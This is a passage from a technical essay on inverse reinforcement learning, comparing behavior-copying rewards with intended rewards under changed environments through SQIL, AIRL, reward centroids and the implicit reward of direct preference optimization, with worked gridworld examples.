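*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) specifies the task in advance, so it doesn't have to choose among possible rewards. It compares an agent's performance with what the agent could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance, so an agent that measures blocks badly but does its best to build a tall tower can still score 1. The score measures how hard an agent pursues a given goal and provides no evidence about whether that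 goal is shorter than a behavior-copying reward.

### A measurement that would decide the question

Researchers could use artificial demonstrators to estimate the last term of the chain rule, the number of bits needed to state the goal once the behavior is known. They would train agents on known rewards, record what each agent does in every state, and search one programming language for the shortest programs that compute the reward, the policy, and the reward from the policy. All three searches would have access to the same planner and world model. If the shortest programs for the policies contained the reward and a call to the planner, Kokotajlo's hypothesis would hold for those agents. If the policies had shorter programs that left the reward out, the behavior-copying reward would be the simpler explanation.

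Finding a short program for the policy proves that a short copying reward exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. If the programming language were small enough, researchers could check every program up to a given length, but the result would hold only for that language.

For human demonstrators, nobody has the true reward to begin with. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person decides. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win his money and be judging his hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging his hand by his confidence. The two goals are exact opposites but lead to the same action. Examining Alice's decision procedure could show which estimate she used, if the parts of the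 procedure mean what they appear to mean.

Researchers have begun to look for similar evidence in language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines internal representations as well as behavior, on the grounds that success at a task becomes a weaker sign of a system's objectives as systems become more capable. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that neither behavioral nor mechanistic tests can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if a test found a goal inside a system, it would not settle whether that goal is the shortest explanation of the system's behavior. For example, even if the newspaper carrier consults the list of subscribers every morning, "turn right" would still be the shorter description of the driving.

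## What constant and copying rewards do under new conditions

A learner that infers the wrong reward may still produce the right behavior. If a person carries cups to the dishwasher and the robot then does the same, a copying reward has worked as well as the intended one would have. A designer who only wants the robot to repeat what it was shown has little reason to care which reward is shorter. The choice matters when the robot must act in conditions that differ from those in the demonstrations.

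### When imitation is the aim

Some engineers use copying rewards on purpose. In behavioral cloning, the simplest way to imitate a demonstrator, small errors lead the agent into states the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger errors. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, instead trained agents by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for demonstrated transitions and 0 for everything else. An agent that has drifted from the recorded states can then earn more reward only by returning to them.

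SQIL gives each demonstrated step in the agent's memory a reward of 1 and each step the agent takes itself a reward of 0, even if that step matches a demonstration. Training draws equally from both kinds of step. As the agent learns to behave like the expert, the average reward for an expert-like step falls toward one half, so SQIL's reward isn't quite the fixed copying reward discussed so far.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether the agents could cope with new starting positions. In a car racing game, they turned the car 90 degrees so that it faced the edge of the track. In a spacecraft landing game, they started the lander somewhere the demonstrations never visited. The table gives average rewards for the racing game and success rates for the landing game. GAIL, the imitation method mentioned earlier, learns its reward from the demonstrations.

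| | Racing, usual start | Racing, new start | Landing, usual start | Landing, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQIL | 704 | 375 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Behavioral cloning | 698 | −45 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| GAIL | −66 | −97 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Expert | 704 | 480 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a reward for copying can produce behavior that nobody demonstrated. The car learned to make a tight turn back onto the road, which it could do because the agents practiced from the new starting positions in worlds whose transitions had not changed. When Reddy and colleagues removed this practice in the landing game, the success rate from new starts fell to 0.12. When they kept the practice but set γ to zero, so that the agent ignored where its actions led, the success rate was 0.41.

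Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a fixed copying reward built from a recording is sufficient for imitation under certain conditions. The expert must always take the same action in a given state, and both the expert and the imitator must keep revisiting all the states they use, without a fixed cycle. Suppose the recording has N steps, and

N ≥ max(800·|S|, 450·log(2/δ)) · τ³ / η²

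where |S| is the number of states and τ is the expert's mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which its position no longer depends on where it started. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator's long-run frequencies of states and actions are within η of the expert's. For any reward between 0 and 1, its average reward per step is also at most η below the expert's.

The proof starts from the fact that a long recording contains nearly everything the expert does. The expert would therefore earn almost 1 per step under the copying reward, and an agent that maximizes this reward must earn at least as much. To earn 1 in a recorded state, the agent has to agree with the expert there. If it seldom disagrees, it spends most of its time in long runs of expert behavior, and over a long run it collects nearly the expert's average reward, whatever the true reward is.

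The designer therefore doesn't need to know the goal, as long as the world stays the same. However, the formula can require a huge number of steps, such as 640 million for 64 states, a mixing time of 5 and η at 0.1. Ciosek acknowledges that the bound can be very loose, and needed far less data in experiments with four simulated walking and running robots. With 16 recorded episodes, the method worked about as well as its competitors, and training took 99 minutes for one robot, compared with 214 for GAIL.

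Ciosek also shows why the expert has to be deterministic. With any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, so ordinary reinforcement learning may not reproduce an expert who randomizes between actions. The log-policy reward described earlier avoids this problem only because it assumes a planner whose objective also rewards randomness.

### A blocked corridor

Suppose a corridor leads from the dining room to the kitchen in four steps, and a route through the garden takes nine. The person always takes the corridor and then stays in the kitchen. The intended reward is 1 for every time step that begins in the kitchen. The copying table gives a reward of 1 for each recorded action, including staying in the kitchen, and 0 for everything else. Someone then puts a cabinet at the end of the corridor, so the last step forward leaves the robot where it is.

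With γ at 0.9, the routes from the dining room have the following values. The constant reward is 1 per step.

| Route | Intended reward | Copying table | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, when open | 6.6 | 10 | 10 |
| Corridor, when blocked | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Garden | 3.9 | 3.9 | 10 |

Under the intended reward, the robot takes the corridor while it is open and goes through the garden once the cabinet blocks it. Under the copying table, the robot still earns 1 for each step forward in the corridor, so it walks up to the cabinet and keeps stepping forward. Under the constant reward, the robot has no reason to prefer any route, before or after the change.

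Knowing the person's complete policy doesn't help. The robot would then also get the copying reward for walking on through the garden, but it would have to give up one reward to turn toward the garden. That route would be worth 9, still less than 10.

An agent that copies a complete policy performs exactly as well in a new world as the old policy does there, so its loss is the gap between that policy and the best one. If only the starting position changes, the agent loses nothing. If a new door cuts the trip to two steps, the best route earns 8.1 under the intended reward, while a copying robot that keeps to the corridor earns 6.6. In the cabinet example, the robot loses all of the reward.

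This comparison assumes that the learner found the intended reward. A robot with a mistaken goal can do worse than one that copies the demonstrator. Suppose the new door leads through a bedroom where someone is asleep. The designer would want the robot to stay out, but the demonstrator never had to choose whether to wake anyone, so a preference for short rewards would leave out the goal of letting people sleep. A robot with the shorter goal would walk through the bedroom, while the copying robot would keep to the corridor.

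Outside the recorded states, the copying table gives every action the same reward. The robot still has a reason to return to a recorded state, which helped SQIL's car, but it has no reason to prefer one action over another if both lead back equally fast. If no recorded state is within reach, the table has the same effect as a constant reward, making all behavior equally good.

Economists face the same problem when they predict the effects of a new policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been high for so long that records of past purchases could hardly show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated buyers' preferences from their behavior under the high tax, then computed how people with those preferences would buy and trade cars under other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would make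 most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Like the copying robot, a model that only reproduced past purchases would have had no basis for predicting different purchases under the new taxes.

The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. It learned travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The reward had 360 million parameters, enough to store habits on particular roads as well as general preferences such as avoiding hills. We can't tell from the improvement alone how much of each the reward contains.

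### Rewards learned in one world and used in another

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for rewards that still work when the transitions change. Their method, AIRL, builds on the idea behind GAIL. A classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to behave so that the classifier mistakes it for the expert. In the simplest version of AIRL, the classifier's estimate that a step came from the expert is

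D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

where π is the agent's policy and f is the learned reward. At the end of successful training, the agent behaves just like the expert, so the classifier can only guess and D is one half everywhere. This requires exp(f(s, a)) to equal π(a | s), so f is log π(a | s), the log-policy reward. Fu and colleagues report that in several of their tests with a changed environment, this reward "simply encourages mimicking the expert policy" and fails to produce the desired behavior.

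They explain the failure by shaping, which adds γ times the value assigned to the next state to the reward and subtracts the value assigned to the current state. Leaving aside the planner's bonus for randomness, the log-policy reward is the intended reward shaped by the demonstrator's values. In the open corridor, the last square before the kitchen has a value of 9 and the square behind it has a value of 8.1. After shaping, stepping forward from the last square has a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and stepping back has a reward of 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. If the learner stores these rewards by state and action, they stay the same when the cabinet is there, so pushing against it has a reward of 0 and turning back still has a reward of −1.71.

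AIRL therefore splits the learned function into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)

The second part, h, can absorb the shaping. After training, the learner discards h and keeps the first part, g, as the reward. The designer restricts g to the state because g could absorb the shaping itself if it also depended on the action. Fu and colleagues prove that g is the true reward plus a constant, and h is the true value function plus a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state and the transitions are deterministic and meet a further condition.

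The further condition excludes worlds such as a ferry that crosses a river at every time step. Suppose the learner adds 0.9 to the reward on the west bank and subtracts 1 on the east bank. With γ at 0.9, this is the same as shaping the reward with values of 0 for the west bank and 1 for the east, so it can't affect any decision while the ferry must keep crossing. If the ferry can later stay at a bank, the added reward on the west bank may keep it there. Fu and colleagues note that letting the agent stay in each state during the demonstrations would satisfy the condition, if it can reach every state.

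They also state the converse, that a reward that leads to the right policy under all transitions must depend only on the state. This seems too strong, because the shaped reward in the corridor also works if the learner stores it as a formula that uses the actual next state. Each push against the cabinet then leaves the robot on a square with a value of 9 and has a reward of 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, so pushing forever totals −9. Going back and through the garden takes 12 steps and totals about −6.2, which is better. Shaping causes trouble when the learner has stored shaped rewards calculated with the old transitions.

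In their transfer tests, Fu and colleagues learned a reward in one environment, then used it to train a new agent in an environment with significantly different transitions. They report that state-only rewards still produced optimal or nearly optimal behavior, while methods that didn't account for reward shaping failed. In small random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state, they could recover that reward exactly. AIRL and GAIL did about equally well on standard tests, but the environment doesn't change in those tests, so they can't show whether a learned reward captures the goal or only favors copying the demonstrations.

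Transfer depends on more than the choice of reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies AIRL's condition on the transitions and how well the learned rewards work with different methods for training the agent. It proposes a hybrid of these methods to improve transfer.

### When an episode can end

A constant reward makes every policy optimal only if every policy runs for the same length of time. Many simulated tasks end when a robot falls over or reaches a target, and the agent receives nothing afterwards. With a constant reward of 1 and γ at 0.99, a robot that falls after 50 steps gets a discounted total of about 39, while one that never falls gets 100. The robot therefore learns to stay upright. With a reward of −1, it learns to end the episode as soon as possible. Only a reward of zero makes all policies equally good.

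Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this effect in the rewards that imitation methods compute from a classifier. GAIL often uses −log(1 − D), which is never negative, so the agent benefits from prolonging the episode whatever the classifier has learned. Another choice, log D, is never positive, so it favors short episodes. Either preference can happen to suit a task, and Kostrikov and colleagues argue that such a preference may give good results even without expert demonstrations.

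GAIL can end up with a constant reward in this way. As Fu and colleagues point out, its classifier D outputs one half for every state and action when training has fully succeeded, so the reward −log(1 − D) is about 0.69 everywhere. A new agent trained on this reward would learn nothing about what the expert was doing, but in a walking task it would still learn not to fall. Its score could be mistaken for evidence that the reward had captured the task.

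When a task requires the agent to finish, an always-positive reward can favor delay over the demonstrated behavior. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal state that ends the episode. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another agent loops back from the second state to the first once before going on to the goal. A classifier trained to distinguish the two gives rewards of about 0.69 for the step from the first state to the second, 1.10 for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the expert's path totals 1.78 and the path with the loop totals 2.44. The expert's path has the higher total only if γ is below about 0.73.

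The plain copying reward has the same problem. If demonstrated actions have a reward of 1 and the goal ends the episode, the expert's path totals 1.99, while going back and forth forever totals about 50. The problem did not arise in the earlier calculations because the demonstrator could keep earning 1 at every step. Giving demonstrated actions a reward of 0 and all others −1 solves it, since the expert's path then totals 0, the highest total possible. In a task without an end, subtracting 1 from every reward would not have changed which policy is best.

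Kostrikov and colleagues recommend also learning a reward for the ended state, so that the classifier can account for whether the expert's episodes end there. Reddy and colleagues tested GAIL with and without this correction. On the video game *Breakout*, where the player loses a life by missing the ball, uncorrected GAIL did better than SQIL, and corrected GAIL did worse. They attribute this to the uncorrected reward, which happened to favor staying alive. On the racing game, both versions of GAIL did badly, so a preference for long episodes was not enough there. SQIL gives an ended episode a reward of zero, and they saw no sign that this mattered much, either in tasks where ending means failure or in landing, where success requires the episode to end.

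### Averaging over the compatible rewards

If many rewards fit the demonstrations, a learner could use their average instead of choosing the shortest. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose this for agents that act in new environments. They argue that picking one compatible reward is too optimistic, since it may not be the right one, while preparing for the worst compatible reward can be too cautious. They therefore look for the policy with the smallest average loss over the compatible rewards. Since a policy's value is linear in the reward, that policy is the best one for the average reward.

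The average depends on how much weight each reward has. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 isn't neutral, because in some worlds one policy is optimal for a larger share of these rewards than another. They choose a different set of rewards, in which every deterministic policy is optimal for the same share.

With that choice, the average is a copying reward. To see why, write any reward that makes the demonstrated policy optimal as

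R(s, a) = V(s) − γ · (the average of V(s′) over the next states s′) − gap(s, a)

The gap is zero for the demonstrated action and zero or more for every other action. Lazzati and Metelli bound the sizes of the values and the gaps and weight all combinations equally. Positive and negative values then cancel out, which removes all information about which states are good, but the gaps remain because none is negative. The average reward is therefore zero for the demonstrated action and the same negative number for every other action, and these two numbers can be rescaled to 1 and 0. For a noisily rational demonstrator, the policy fixes the gaps, and the values cancel out in the same way, leaving the log-policy reward.

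This way of arriving at the copying reward doesn't involve description length. It also makes it less likely that a designer could avoid copying by refusing to choose among the candidate rewards, since a learner that stays neutral among them copies. Copying is harmless in the original world, where Lazzati and Metelli prove that the best policy for the average reward is also optimal for the true one.

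In a new environment, the learner replays the recorded actions. In one simulation by Lazzati and Metelli, the demonstrator moved right for a few cells on a 10-by-10 grid and then stopped. They then reversed the arrow actions, so that pressing left moved the agent right. The policy from the average reward closely resembled one chosen to match the demonstrator's frequencies of states and actions as well as the new environment allowed. They note that Fu and colleagues had already found the log-policy reward unreliable in new environments. They defend it because it minimizes the average error when the learner has no further information.

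A smaller version shows how misleading the outcome of such a test can be. Suppose the demonstrator pressed right in cells 1, 2 and 3 and stayed in cell 4. There are five actions, and Lazzati and Metelli's procedure gives every action in an unvisited cell a reward of one fifth, the average over all the actions the demonstrator might have taken there. A robot now starts in cell 1 with the arrows reversed. If γ is 0.7, its best policy is to press right, which earns 1 but moves it left to the unvisited cell 0, then return and repeat. The value of this policy is 2.2, compared with 1.1 for walking to cell 4 and staying there. If γ is 0.95, walking to cell 4 is better, with a value of 17.1 compared with 12.2 for going back and forth.

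The patient robot ends up where the demonstrator stopped because "stay", the action recorded there, is the only recorded action whose effect is still the same. An observer might conclude that the robot has learned the goal, but it would have had no reason to remain there if the reversal had also changed what "stay" does.

The best policy is the one for the weighted average reward, whatever the weights, so a learner could also weight rewards by their description length. In the blocked corridor, let the intended reward have weight p and the copying table have weight 1 − p. Pushing against the cabinet is worth 10 × (1 − p). Going through the garden is worth 3.9 under both rewards, so the robot takes the garden route if p is above about 0.61. The intended reward gets a weight of two thirds, which is enough, if its total length is just one bit shorter than the table's. If the table is one bit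 shorter, the robot pushes against the cabinet.

### Rewards implicit in language models

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. One approach first trains a separate reward model to score answers. Another, direct preference optimization, adjusts the language model directly and never produces a separate reward. The trained model nevertheless defines one, called its implicit reward. In the notation used here, for a prompt x and an answer y, it is

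r(x, y) = (1/β) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the trained model, π₀ is the model before this training, and 1/β is the strength of a penalty for departing from π₀. If training doubles the probability of an answer and β is 10, the implicit reward of that answer is about 0.07.

The implicit reward looks like the log-policy reward, with the probabilities measured relative to those of the earlier model. If we treat the whole answer as one action, there are no later states, so shaping can only add a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect how answers to the same prompt compare. If training succeeds completely and the comparisons follow the assumed model, the implicit reward therefore ranks those answers exactly as the reward behind the comparisons does, even though it has the form of a copying reward.

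The same ratio is closer to a copying reward when the developers train the model on answers written by demonstrators. It then measures how much more likely the demonstrators are than the earlier model to write a given answer. If the demonstrators begin every answer with a greeting, the ratio rewards greetings, just as the copying table in the kitchen rewards crossing the room first. When the developers train on comparisons instead, a greeting earns a higher reward only if the people comparing answers favor it or if it happens to accompany the answers they prefer.

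Text has no direct equivalent of a blocked corridor, since adding a word to an answer always has the same effect on the text. The new conditions are instead unfamiliar prompts and wording. In these conditions, the implicit reward depends on the probability that the trained model assigns to every word, including words that have little to do with the quality of the answer. A separate reward model gives the finished answer a single score, so it doesn't have to predict the wording. With unlimited comparisons, the two would rank answers alike, but with limited comparisons they can rank answers to new prompts differently, depending on how each network generalizes.
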